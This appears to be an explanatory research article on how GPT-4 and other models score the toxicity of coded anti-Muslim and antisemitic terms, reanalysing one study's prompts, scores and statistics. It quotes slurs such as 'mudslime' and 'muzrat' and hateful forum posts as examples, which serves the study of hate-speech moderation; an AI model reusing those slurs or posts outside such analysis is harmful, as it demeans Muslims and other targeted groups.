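# Can GPT-4 and similar models judge the toxicity of coded hate terms, and how much does context drive their scores?

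## Coded group names and what a toxicity score measures

Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, asked GPT-4 to score social media posts from 0 (no hate) to 1 (extreme hate speech toward Muslims). Two posts used "Mohammedan", an outdated name for Muslims, and GPT-4 scored one 0.1 and the other 0.9.

Platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they use software to find the hateful ones. This software includes classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories, and chat models like GPT-4, which take instructions in plain language. Both can usually detect well-known insults, but coded terms are harder. A coded term is a word or phrase that refers to a group with contempt while looking harmless or obscure to outsiders. People on forums such as 4chan, Gab and Telegram use such terms partly to evade moderation. Whether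 the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 is a fault depends on what kind of word "Mohammedan" is and what the score was supposed to measure.

### Kinds of term

"Mohammedan" is an outdated name, meaning a group name that was once standard but that people now avoid, often because the group rejects it. Many Muslims object that it implies they worship Muhammad rather than God. The word is hard for a machine to judge because it became less acceptable without any change in its spelling or dictionary meaning. Older books and newspapers use it without ill will, and a model's training text presumably includes many of them.

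A distorted name is a group's name respelled or blended with an insulting word, as in "mudslime" for "Muslim". These names are hard to detect because they are rare. A filter that uses a word list misses any spelling not on the list, and a classifier's training data may contain too few examples for it to link the word to Muslims. Once a system recognizes the word, judging its toxicity is fairly easy, because hardly anyone uses it kindly.

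Ordinary words pose the opposite problem, since every system has them and most of their uses are innocent. Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, photographed a sign in a Texas hotel that welcomed loyalty-club members as "globalists". They set it beside a post complaining that "globalists" want "us" run by the elites, which repeats the old charge that Jews are loyal to a world order rather than to their own countries. First names can work the same way. Mustafa and colleagues quote two posts that no word list can tell apart, one from the video site Bitchute that ends "pack your bags abdul" and one from Telegram that honours the Pakistani humanitarian Abdul Sattar Edhi.

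A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most hearers and a second, often hateful one for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses "cosmopolitan" as its standard example, which many people hear as "worldly" and a few hear as "Jewish". If challenged, the speaker can always claim the innocent meaning. Dog whistles overlap only partly with the previous category. "Globalist" often works as a dog whistle, but "Abdul" in a taunt hardly does, because the target is supposed to get the message. Some dog whistles, such as "law and order", name no group. Users also switch to new expressions as outsiders catch on, so any list of dog whistles goes out of date.

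Even open slurs, such as the N-word, can be difficult to judge, because people also quote slurs to condemn them, and members of the insulted group reclaim them. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, the toxicity classifier of Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They list reclaimed slurs among the texts that the classifier flags too often.

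### Knowing the term, spotting it, rating the post

Writers often say that a model "understands" a coded term, which can refer to several abilities. One is knowing the hidden meaning, as when a model correctly explains what "globalist" means to antisemites. Another is telling whether a particular writer means it that way, which requires seeing the sentence and sometimes knowing the speaker and the forum. A third is rating severity, which is a judgement about the whole text. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested these separately. They asked GPT-3 for the covert meanings of listed terms, asked GPT-4 to find the dog whistle in a handful of real messages, and collected toxicity scores from Perspective for sentences containing dog whistles.

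Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. A model could explain "globalist" accurately and still flag the hotel sign. It could also correctly give a post a score of 0.9 without recognising the group name, if the rest of the post calls for mass deportation. High scores for posts that contain coded terms therefore don't establish that a model recognises the terms.

Severity needs its own scale, and *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses one that runs from neutral or supportive speech through disrespect, insult, humiliation and dehumanisation to incitement of violence and calls for genocide. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same ten questions about social media comments that human annotators had answered. The models' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the annotators' did (a rank correlation of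 0.916, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the models seemed to have a much higher threshold than people for marking a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal. That may matter for distorted names that blend a group with vermin, where the dehumanising part is a few letters inside one word.

Hate also differs from toxicity, though many studies measure one and report the other. Hartmann and colleagues describe toxicity as rude or unreasonable language of any kind, and hate speech as attacks on people over protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. A speech against "the cosmopolitan agenda" can therefore be hateful even when its language is polite.

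### What the numbers mean

A chat model asked for a score generates the digits the same way it generates any other text. The prompt usually defines only the two ends of the scale and leaves the values in between to the model. Mustafa and colleagues' prompt defined 0 as "no hate or negativity" and 1 as extreme hate speech. On that scale, 0.5 is already a good way toward extreme hate, yet the paper treats it as a "neutral baseline" in its statistical test.

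The number range a model is given can change its scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade answers to maths, coding and writing tasks on thirteen different ranges, with everything else held fixed. After conversion to a common 100-point scale, 14.2% of the grades differed by more than ten points from the grade on a 0-to-5 scale. None of these tasks involved rating toxicity, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested that with ten recent models and 521 sentences that fifteen people had each rated from 1 to 7. Changing only the range shifted a model's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, nearly a sixth of the scale. Most of that shift came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which zero looks like "neutral". Without that scale, the ranges differed by 0.07 points on average, and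 the models' averages were typically within 0.16 points of the human ones. So a plain request for a number between 0 and 1 probably doesn't produce wildly unstable scores, at least for sentences like these, which another chat model had written to order, though the same may not be true for forum slang.

A classifier's confidence is a different quantity from severity. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service for developers, describes each category score as the model's confidence that the text or image contains content of that category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.86 means the model has fairly high confidence that the picture contains violence, however severe that violence is. A hate score of 0.5 from such a system indicates uncertainty about whether the text is hateful, and the text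 might be a mild jibe or a veiled call for murder.

Perspective API estimates how readers would react to a comment. Much of the research on coded terms relies on the service, which shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Jigsaw's documentation, in a passage that a user quoted on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" with a score of 0.8, which means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. On that reading, a score of 0.5 means that half would.

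That reading has not held up well. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues took 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label each one. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 chance of being toxic by majority vote. They point out that doubling the score does not mean a text is twice as likely to be abusive, or twice as abusive. This may be partly because Jigsaw normalises its scores against a collection that is half toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues report, whereas most real conversations contain far less abuse. There is also no single typical reader whose judgment a score could predict. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants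 disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

For coded terms, the definition of toxicity is a bigger problem than the score's calibration. Perspective defines toxicity by how readers react, so "You are an idiot" deserves a high score because nearly everyone finds it rude, even though it is mild. A dog whistle works because most readers don't notice it, so even a perfect estimate of the average reader's reaction to a hateful one would be low. That score would be correct by Perspective's definition but useless to a moderator looking for hate.

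*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used language models instead of Perspective because Perspective outputs a likelihood rather than a severity. An OpenAI model's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.77. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that Perspective rated toxicity 0.82 points lower than people did, but they got that figure by converting a probability to a 1-to-7 severity scale, so some of the gap may come from comparing two different quantities.

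The last type of output is a yes/no flag, where 0.5 can only be an average, meaning that half of the texts in a batch were flagged. Most flags come from applying a cut-off to a score, and the cut-off matters a great deal. For one of the election candidates, Vidgen and colleagues counted two toxic tweets with a cut-off of 0.8 and ten with 0.7. Scores also change as companies retrain their models. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that ran a well-known set of prompts through a later version of Perspective and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. This alone makes a score hard to interpret without a date and a model name.

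### Precision, recall and F1

Studies that use flags usually report how well the flags match human labels. Suppose 20 out of 100 posts are hateful, and a system flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Its recall is the share of hateful posts that it flagged, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here, and it drops sharply if either is poor. Accuracy would be 85%, which sounds better than it is because a system that flagged nothing would score 80%.

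Detecting coded terms tends to involve a trade-off between precision and recall. Kikkisetti and colleagues trained one classifier on whole posts and another on the coded antisemitic terms within them. The whole-post classifier had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.83, while the coded-term classifier had a higher recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.73. The paper describes a test set in which 95 of 132 posts were antisemitic, so the coded-term classifier was barely more precise than flagging every post, which would have given a precision of 0.72 and perfect recall. The paper also reports a precision of 0.92 for a rule that flags a post whenever either classifier does. That rule keeps every false positive from both classifiers, so its precision on the same 132 posts could not have exceeded about 0.74, which suggests an error in the results reported for it.

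### Changing the name or changing the sentence

To find out what drives a score, a researcher needs a minimal pair, which is two texts that differ in only one element, so any difference in score must come from that element. There are two ways to build a minimal pair for group names.

One way to isolate the effect of a group name is to change the name and keep the rest of the sentence. "[Group] are ruining this town" can be filled with "Jews", a slur or "cosmopolitans", and any change in the score then comes from the name. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes using the same method to produce training data. The company filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" either with a real group, to make a hateful example, or with a random object such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. The method can produce some stilted sentences that hardly anyone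 would write, and a dog whistle may stop working as one in a sentence that no insider would use.

The other way is to keep the name and change the sentence: "My Mohammedan neighbours brought us dinner" against "My Mohammedan neighbours should be thrown out". This measures how far the score follows the context. A large difference is no sign of error, though, since the second sentence really is worse, and it would be worse with "Muslim" in it too. To separate the two influences a study needs both sentences with both names. If a model gave the friendly sentence 0 with "Muslim" and 0.1 with "Mohammedan", and the hostile one 0.85 and 0.9, the old name would be adding very little and the sentence nearly everything. (Those four numbers are invented.)

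GPT-4's scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are for two posts that Mustafa and colleagues found rather than wrote. One mentions "Mohammedan friends" who will give somebody a boost, and the other predicts that France will fall to "mohammedan wretches". Both use the same name, but they differ in topic and tone, and only the second adds an insult. Mustafa and colleagues report no score for either post with "Muslim" in place of "Mohammedan".

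## GPT-4's scores for distorted names for Muslims

GPT-4's scores for "Mohammedan" ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, but its scores for distorted names were all between 0.85 and 1 in the posts that Mustafa and colleagues list in their results. The researchers conclude that language models understand these distorted names. That is probably true of GPT-4, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem, and the best evidence comes from a single post.

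### The posts and the prompt

The study, first posted in March 2025 and later revised, draws on about 63,600 posts, 85% of them from 4chan. Mustafa and colleagues gathered them with seed terms, a starting list of words that people already use against Muslims. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) describes the same approach for antisemitic posts. The approach finds a lot of hate quickly, but Mustafa and colleagues count any post that uses one of the terms as Islamophobic, so a post that quotes a slur to complain about it would count too.

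The reported Cohen's kappa for the human annotation is 0.8. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. If two people would agree on half the posts by chance, a kappa of 0.8 means they agreed on 90% of them. That is good agreement on which category each post belongs to, but the annotators did not rate how severe the posts were.

The scoring test used posts with five terms, four of them distorted names and the fifth "Mohammedan". Most posts in the collection combine these terms with open abuse, which Mustafa and colleagues believed a language model could easily flag, so they preferred posts with little other abuse. This was sensible because it gave the model less to judge besides the term itself.

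The prompt asked for a brief explanation with each score and named Muslims as the target of the hate. Naming the target is natural in a study of Islamophobia, but it gives the model a large hint. Even if "mudslime" had never appeared in its training data, the model could infer from the prompt that the word referred to Muslims.

### Five posts and their scores

The table paraphrases the five posts with distorted names and gives GPT-4's scores. The last column, which is not from the study, describes what would remain if the writer had used "Muslim" or "Islam" instead.

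| Post | GPT-4's score | With the ordinary name |
|---|---|---|
| A man was born and raised in a Muslim country, and he is a [name] | 0.9 | A plain statement about a man's background |
| The Bernoullis, a family of mathematicians, did more for humanity than every [name] since the golden age | 0.85 | A slight on Muslims, without an insulting word |
| The writer has read a woman's name and knows she is one of "abdul's" [name] kind | 1 | A taunt that still relies on the first name |
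| There is no place for [name] in Trump's world | 1 | Still a claim that Muslims do not belong |
| The writer owns nothing to do with [name] and would burn it if he did | 1 | Still open hostility to Islam |

The post about the man's background is the most informative. Without the distorted name it contains nothing hateful, so its score of 0.9 is hard to explain unless GPT-4 took the name as an insult. GPT-4's explanation also describes the word as derogatory and cites "a clear intention to offend". Even this post gave GPT-4 some context for the name, though, because it mentions a Muslim country twice.

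The last two posts in the table show much less about how GPT-4 judges the names themselves, because each post would be hostile with any name in it. Besides the name, GPT-4's explanations cite the burning in one post and the suggestion that Muslims are unwelcome in the other.

GPT-4 gave an odd explanation for its high score on the Bernoulli post. It identified the distorted name as hate speech and then cited "the extreme hateful language used", but the rest of the post is a sneer about the history of science. Either GPT-4 counted that one word as extreme language or the phrase is boilerplate. We can't tell which from the explanation, since the stated reason may not be what produced the score.

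### Why a respelled word may be easy

Mustafa and colleagues call these names "out-of-vocabulary", a term from older language software that could not process words missing from its list. Current models can process any string of letters because they split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. Whether the pieces help a model interpret a distorted name depends on how much of the original words they contain.

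Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein tested this on BERT, an early Google language model, in *Will it Unblend?* (2020). They used words that had just appeared in the New York Times for the first time, including 170 compounds, which keep both source words whole, like "quizmaker", and 142 blends, which fuse them, like "hatriotism" from "hate" and "patriotism". They gave BERT each word in its original sentence, then the same sentence with the source words written out separately, and measured how similar BERT's internal representations of the two versions were. The representations were very similar for compounds but much less similar for blends.

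Missing letters explained most of BERT's difficulty with blends. To test whether the cause was instead that blends tend to express stranger ideas, the researchers made artificial blends by deleting letters from the compounds. BERT had nearly as much trouble with these as with real blends.

The distorted names vary by that standard. "Mudslime" contains "mud" and "slime" whole and adds only a "d" and an "e" to "Muslim". "Pislam" contains all of "Islam". The target and the insult are visible in both names. "Muzrat" contains "rat" but only a respelled first syllable of "Muslim". "Muzzies" is a shortened name with an ending like the one in "Aussies". It has no insulting part, yet the post that used it scored 1.

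The parts of a blended word can also be misleading. For example, "mudslime" read literally is a substance. *Can AI mimic the human ability to define neologisms?* (2025) describes research in which AI models worked through the components of a blend but often didn't fully reach the combined meaning. That weakness probably matters little for distorted names, because the components already express contempt and, here, the prompt supplied the target.

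Ordinary words with a new meaning don't give a model the clue that a distorted name does. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on 2,505 recent English words and phrases, and found that models tended to give literal definitions and translations of existing words with new senses. In one example, a model defined "angel shot" as a whiskey cocktail, when it is a code that tells a bartender a customer is in danger. GPT-4's high scores for distorted names are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle codes like "globalist".

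A model may also be able to work out a word's meaning from the rest of the sentence, without recognizing its parts or remembering the word. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on new Korean words. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol defined 19.5% of the words that appeared after its training data ended, and 41.5% when it also saw one sentence that used the word. In another task, the models had to choose which of four words filled a gap, and they were right 86% of the time even for words they could not define.

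Posts from 4chan offer many such clues. Few groups could fill the gap in "no place for ___ in Trump's world", and fewer still once the prompt has mentioned Muslims. GPT-4 may well have known all four distorted names from its training data, but it could have produced similar scores by inferring each name's meaning from its parts, or by guessing from the sentence and the prompt.

### What the t-test shows

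Mustafa and colleagues also ran a one-sample t-test, which checks whether an average differs from a fixed number by more than chance would explain. They compared GPT-4's average score of 0.8767 with 0.5 and got t = 10.78 and p = 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁴. They do not state how many posts they used, but the other figures nearly determine it.

The formula is

t = (mean − baseline) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, and n is the number of posts. The mean is 0.3767 above the baseline, so s ÷ √n must be 0.3767 ÷ 10.78, or about 0.0349. Many pairs of values satisfy this, such as 25 posts with a spread of 0.17 or 100 posts with a spread of 0.35.

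The p-value narrows the choice, because the same t gives a smaller p with more posts. In a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, 47 posts would give 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 48 would give 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the reported value lies between them and matches neither. In a one-sided test, 45 posts would give 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, which agrees with the reported value within the rounding of t.

The average also suggests there were 45 posts. All the scores in the paper's table of examples are multiples of 0.05, so the total for the whole test should be one too. A total of 39.45 over 45 posts gives the reported average of 0.8767, but no multiple of 0.05 gives that average for 47 or 48 posts. The test therefore probably covered 45 posts, with a standard deviation of 0.0349 × √45, or about 0.23.

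That spread is wide for an average so near the top of the scale, so some scores must have been low. If the lowest score is a and the highest is 1, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) can't exceed (1 − mean) × (mean − a). Here the variance is about 0.054 and 1 − mean is 0.1233, so at least one post must have scored about 0.44 or lower, far below the listed scores for distorted names. For example, four posts at 0.1 and 41 at 0.95 would come close to the reported average and spread. The low scores may all belong to posts with "Mohammedan", but it's also possible that GPT-4 missed a distorted name or two.

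The test rules out an average GPT-4 score of 0.5 for such posts, but that average was already unlikely. The posts come from a collection that is mostly from 4chan, and the researchers picked them because they contain a term of contempt for Muslims. Even if GPT-4 had ignored the names and judged only the rest of each post, the average could have been well above 0.5. A larger sample would make p smaller but still wouldn't show whether the names affected the scores.

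### Comparisons the study lacks

The most useful addition would be to score the same posts with "Muslim" in place of the distorted name. The score would probably fall a lot for the post about the man's background, but it might hardly change for the post about burning.

Replacing the name in a forum post with a blank would test something slightly different. If GPT-4 still gave the post 0.9, it would not have needed the name to reach that score. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *HALTT* while building a list of words that have both harmless and derogatory senses. They showed a small language model the dictionary definitions of each word but not the word itself, so that it could not rely on what it had learned about the word in training.

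The test also has no harmless posts, so a model that called everything hateful would get a perfect score. Word lists pick up many harmless or merely rude texts. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which keyword matching had a false-positive rate of up to 76% at telling hate from other offensive language. The rate for distorted names should be much lower, though not zero, because they have few innocent uses.

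Existing test sets offer some examples of how to do this. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) tests slurs in hateful sentences alongside harmless words that look the same and slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed. The earlier *HateCheck* (2020) asked members of the affected groups whether its examples of reclaimed slurs were realistic. Distorted names would need different controls. "Mudslime" has no harmless lookalike, and its most likely innocent uses are quotations, such as a parent reporting what classmates called her son. A moderation system that can't distinguish that report from the insult would block posts by the people it is meant to protect.

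The study has no human severity ratings to compare with GPT-4's, so we can't say whether 0.85 is right for the Bernoulli post or whether the post about burning deserves the maximum of 1. The burning post would presumably rank well below the worst on Sachdeva and Boudol's scale, which has calls for genocide at the top. It is also aimed at a religion and its objects rather than directly at people, which would matter to some raters. GPT-4 still treated it as extreme hate toward Muslims. Three of the five posts scored 1, so a post that calls for murder could not score higher.

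Getting good ratings would take some work. An article in The Conversation describes a classifier that sorts tweets into no, weak and strong Islamophobia. It was right 77% of the time but had trouble with the weak category, which overlapped with both others. Who does the rating also matters. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) collected judgements of harm from people in the groups that the slurs target, and examined how well language models could reproduce them. Taking the same approach to the distorted names would mean asking Muslims to rate them.

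### Sorting posts into themes

Mustafa and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could classify posts by the kind of Islamophobia they expressed. Three researchers labelled 350 randomly chosen posts by theme, and GPT-4 sorted posts into the same five themes.

| Theme | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prophet Muhammad | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Islam as a religion | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
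| Racism | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Oppression of women | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Muslim immigrants | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 found most of the posts about Islam, but a third of the posts it put under that theme belonged elsewhere. It missed more than half of the posts about immigrants and about the oppression of women. GPT-4 may have used "Islam" as a default when a post had no clearer subject.

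Mustafa and colleagues think that telltale words explain the better results. For example, posts about Muhammad often call him a paedophile, and a model that spots the accusation needs to understand little else. Posts about immigrants have no such telltale words. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 recognises the terms as disrespectful but struggles to identify the theme.

Some of the confusion may arise because the themes overlap. One of the paper's two examples for immigration calls on readers to "get rid of" a group of people, using a slur about their skin colour. It mentions neither immigration nor Islam, and an annotator could just as easily have labelled it racism. If GPT-4 did so, its answer would count as an error in the study.

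The prompt for this task told GPT-4 that the posts were Islamophobic, so the F1 scores measure how well it sorted them by theme, not whether it could detect hate. A low score for the immigrant theme therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 would have judged those posts harmless. In many posts, the surrounding words reveal the theme, so GPT-4 could have sorted them without understanding the distorted names.

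### No repeat on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on a model from 2025 or 2026. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 in several languages without giving it worked examples, but on hate speech in general rather than on these names.

Newer models probably know more slang. In the Korean tests by Kim, Jeon and Lee, GPT-4o could define 22.1% of the words that predated its training cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol could define 57.5%. But we would learn little from giving a newer model the same posts and prompt, because GPT-4's listed scores for distorted names were already close to the maximum. Scoring the posts again with "Muslim" in place of each distorted name would be far more useful, and if there were 45 posts, it would take only 45 more requests.

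## GPT-4's scores for "Mohammedan" and "Abdul"

"Mohammedan" was ordinary English for about three centuries and "Abdul" is a common name, so GPT-4 had to work out from the rest of the post whether the writer meant any harm. Distorted names, by contrast, are insults almost wherever they appear, so a model that scores every one of them near 1 will seldom be far wrong. Mustafa and colleagues list two scored posts with "Mohammedan" and two with "Abdul". They think GPT-4 relied on context to judge "Mohammedan" and overlooked "Abdul", but they did not change any of the posts to check.

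### How "Mohammedan" became offensive

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "Mohammedan" to 1681, and Dictionary.com dates it to between 1675 and 1685. The word meant a follower of Muhammad, or anything to do with Islam, and European writers used it routinely into the 1960s. Dictionary.com quotes a sentence from Time magazine's archive about a place where "Christian, Mohammedan and Jew had lived side by side in peace".

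Some object that "Mohammedan" implies worship of Muhammad because it resembles "Christian", which comes from the name of someone Christians do worship. Islamway's *The Name of Our Religion Is Islam*, written from a Muslim point of view, says some Europeans may have wanted to portray Muslims as a cult around one man, while others may have reasoned by analogy with their own religion. *Muhammadans*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, calls the word "both inaccurate and offensive". One reason it gives is that the Arabic equivalent, al-Muhammadiya, refers to sects that mainstream Islam regards as heretical, though an orthodox reform movement in Indonesia uses the same name.

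English-speaking institutions were slow to drop the word. The historian Hamilton Gibb kept *Mohammedanism* as the title of his survey of Islam, although he wrote on its first page that modern Muslims disliked the term. In *Mohammedanism, Mohammedans, etc*, the American librarian Sanford Berman (1971) attacked the Library of Congress for using that phrase as a subject heading. He considered the matter a "virtually open and shut case" and quoted a Webster's dictionary that already described the word as usually offensive to believers. Today the Women's Media Center's guide to fair language, *Unspinning the Spin*, tells writers never to use it.

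Dictionaries still don't label "Mohammedan" consistently. Merriam-Webster calls it "dated, often offensive", but the children's definition on the same page and Dictionary.com's American definition have no warning.

### The mistaken Arabic suffix

Mustafa and colleagues instead trace the "-dan" in "Mohammedan" to tanween, an "n" sound that Arabic adds to the end of many nouns. They say it is unclear whether users of hate speech created the ending to carry an extra meaning.

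Dictionary.com derives "Mohammedan" from "Muhammad" plus "-an", the English ending also found in "Lutheran", so the "d" belongs to the prophet's name. The mistake is understandable because Arabic grammar does produce the form "Muhammadan", with tanween, but that form means Muhammad himself, not a follower. The word was in use by the 1680s, so it could not have been invented on a modern forum.

Mustafa and colleagues say in one passage that the word has "a derogatory intent" whatever its origin, and in another that it is "a neutral word in general" that context can make hateful. GPT-4's score of 0.1 was clearly too low if the word always expresses contempt, but it could be correct if the word is neutral until context changes it. The dictionaries support something in between, since "often offensive" implies that the word is sometimes inoffensive.

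### Where the word survives

"Mohammedan" is still in everyday use in South Asian football. Mohammedan Sporting Club, founded in Kolkata in 1891, lost 4–0 at home in November 2026, and IANS's *Second-half surge earns Rajasthan United a comfortable win over Mohammedan SC* (2026) describes how the visitors kept "the Mohammedan backline under steady pressure". In Dhaka, members of the Muslim Sports Club, founded in 1927, renamed it Mohammedan Sporting Club nine years later.

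Syed Ahmad Khan, a nineteenth-century Indian Muslim reformer, wrote "we Mahomedans" in his reply to a British official's book about Indian Muslims. The Collins dictionary definition on Dictionary.com, in which "Mohammedan" was "never used among Muslims", is therefore wrong.

Indian lawyers also use "Mohammedan". Mittal (2025), in *Mohammedan Law*, reports a Supreme Court ruling on a widow's share of her husband's estate. The headline uses the older term for the body of law ("Mohammedan Law") and the modern one for the woman ("Muslim widow"). A 2026 petition to the same court, available from the Supreme Court Observer (2026), attaches extracts on inheritance from a standard textbook, Sir Dinshah Fardunji Mulla's *Principles of Mahomedan Law*.

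None of these uses is hostile, but a moderation system that treated the word as a slur would flag them all, and many of the people it penalised would be Muslims talking about their own football club.

### What GPT-4 wrote about each post

The post that scored 0.1 reads, "Their Mohammedan friends will give them a quick boost at the start." GPT-4's explanation begins with the statement that the text contains no hate speech toward Muslims "or any form of negativity". That description fits a score of 0 on the prompt's scale, so something else must account for the 0.1.

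In the next sentence of its explanation, GPT-4 wrote that "Mohammedan" is outdated and that some people might consider it disrespectful, because it wrongly implies that Muslims worship Muhammad. This agrees with the encyclopedia but is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no negativity of any form. GPT-4 then set the objection aside because the writer didn't seem to have "harmful intent", although the prompt had asked about hate and negativity without mentioning intent. It is reasonable to consider intent when judging hate, but a name can be disrespectful even when the speaker means no harm, which is the usual complaint about outdated names.

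GPT-4's last step is its weakest. It called the message "neutral or even slightly positive" because the friends are giving somebody a boost, but we don't know who is being helped. If the writer dislikes "them", "their Mohammedan friends" may be an accusation, like a politician's opponents mentioning his "rich friends". On a forum where people joke about terrorism, a quick boost at the start could even mean an explosion. It could also be a harmless remark about an election or a game. Nothing in the sentence confirms or rules out the friendly reading GPT-4 chose.

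The post that scored 0.9 reads, "France will probably be the first country to fall to the mohammedan wretches." GPT-4 called this a clear example of hate speech for two reasons. One was that "wretches" is derogatory language that serves to "dehumanize and demean" Muslims. "Demean" is fair, but "dehumanize" is a stretch, because "wretch" means a miserable or contemptible person.

GPT-4's other reason was that the text "assumes and promotes a negative outcome", the fall of France, because of the presence of Muslims. The writer does assume that outcome, but seems to dread it rather than promote it. GPT-4 added the part about the presence of Muslims itself, probably correctly. A historian can write that France fell to the Germans in 1940 without insulting anybody. This prediction is hateful because it evokes the familiar far-right claim that Muslims living in Europe are conquering the continent,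 and GPT-4 seems to have identified that claim from very few words.

GPT-4 did not describe "Mohammedan" as outdated or disrespectful in this explanation. The word appears only in brackets after "Muslims", to show whom the writer is insulting. The explanation therefore doesn't support Mustafa and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 considered it a negative term here. GPT-4 mentioned that the name is offensive only for the post it scored 0.1.

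### Did "wretches" change the score?

Mustafa and colleagues attribute the higher score to "wretches". That word may well have contributed, but the two posts share only three words: "will", "the" and the group name. The lower-scoring post mentions friends instead of wretches. The posts also differ in whether they describe help or a conquest, whether they name a country, and whether they capitalize "Mohammedan". Any of these differences could have affected the score, and several probably did.

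Separating them would require minimal pairs. The table shows a grid of sentences that would form such pairs, with the two scores the study reports. The study does not include the "newcomers" and "welcome" versions, or the one that puts "wretches" into the sentence about a boost.

| Sentence | With "Muslim" | With "Mohammedan" |
|---|---|---|
| France will probably be the first country to welcome the [name] newcomers | No score | No score |
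| France will probably be the first country to welcome the [name] wretches | No score | No score |
| France will probably be the first country to fall to the [name] newcomers | No score | No score |
| France will probably be the first country to fall to the [name] wretches | No score | 0.9 |
| Their [name] friends will give them a quick boost at the start | No score | 0.1 |
| Their [name] wretches will give them a quick boost at the start | No score | No score |

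The study has scores for two of the table's twelve cells, and those two differ in more than one way. Comparing the columns within a row would show the effect of the name. Comparing "newcomers" with "wretches" would show the effect of the insult, and comparing "welcome" with "fall to" would show the effect of the threat.

Mustafa and colleagues' reading contains two claims, and they need different amounts of evidence. The claim that "wretches" raised the score needs only two cells, the sentence about France falling with "wretches" and the same sentence with "newcomers". The claim that "wretches" also made GPT-4 treat "Mohammedan" as a negative term is about how the two words combine, so it needs four. For each noun, we would calculate

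effect of the name = score with "Mohammedan" − score with "Muslim"

and then check whether the effect is larger beside "wretches" than beside "newcomers". If it is the same in both, the insult adds to the score but doesn't change how GPT-4 treats the name.

Even the full grid could understate the effect of the name in the most hostile sentence, because a score of 0.9 leaves little room below the maximum of 1. Welcoming "wretches" also sounds sarcastic, and a model might react to the sarcasm. A chat model can give the same text different scores on different runs, so each cell would need several runs. Ten runs per cell would come to 120 requests, which would cost little, but a convincing result would also need more than two basic sentences.

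I suspect the prediction about France matters at least as much as the insult. "France will fall to the Muslims" is recognisable propaganda, even without a rude word. The study's examples include a similar post, which declares that "Mohammedans are incompatible with Western Society". That post has no insulting noun and doesn't mention conquest, and it would still be hostile if "Muslims" replaced the old name. Mustafa and colleagues do not report a GPT-4 score for it.

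### "Abdul" as a taunt

Among the posts with distorted names that GPT-4 scored 1, the one about a woman's name and the one about Trump's world also address somebody as "Abdul". GPT-4's explanations cover the distorted names but not "Abdul".

When a stranger uses "Abdul" this way, the insult is in treating one Muslim name as if it fit all Muslims. The same sentence would be ordinary if the person addressed were really called Abdul. Mustafa and colleagues comment only on the post about the woman's name. They suggest that GPT-4 took "abdul" for the real name of the person addressed, which the human annotators knew it was not. They also predict, but did not test, that without the distorted name GPT-4 would have been less likely to label the post correctly and would have scored it lower.

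GPT-4's omission of "Abdul" is only weak evidence that it missed the taunt. The prompt asked for a brief explanation, and the distorted name was the most obvious thing to include. The post also received the maximum score, so recognising the taunt could not have raised it.

Testing the prediction would not settle the matter either. Without the distorted name, the post would read something like "Sure abdul, but I read her name so I know she's your kind". A lower score would be unsurprising, because the post would have lost its worst word, and it would not show whether GPT-4 had understood the remaining taunt. A better test would compare this version with one that changes "abdul" to "dave". If both got the same score, the name would have no measurable effect. If the "abdul" version scored higher, GPT-4 would be responding to the name, though perhaps only because it links the post to Muslims.

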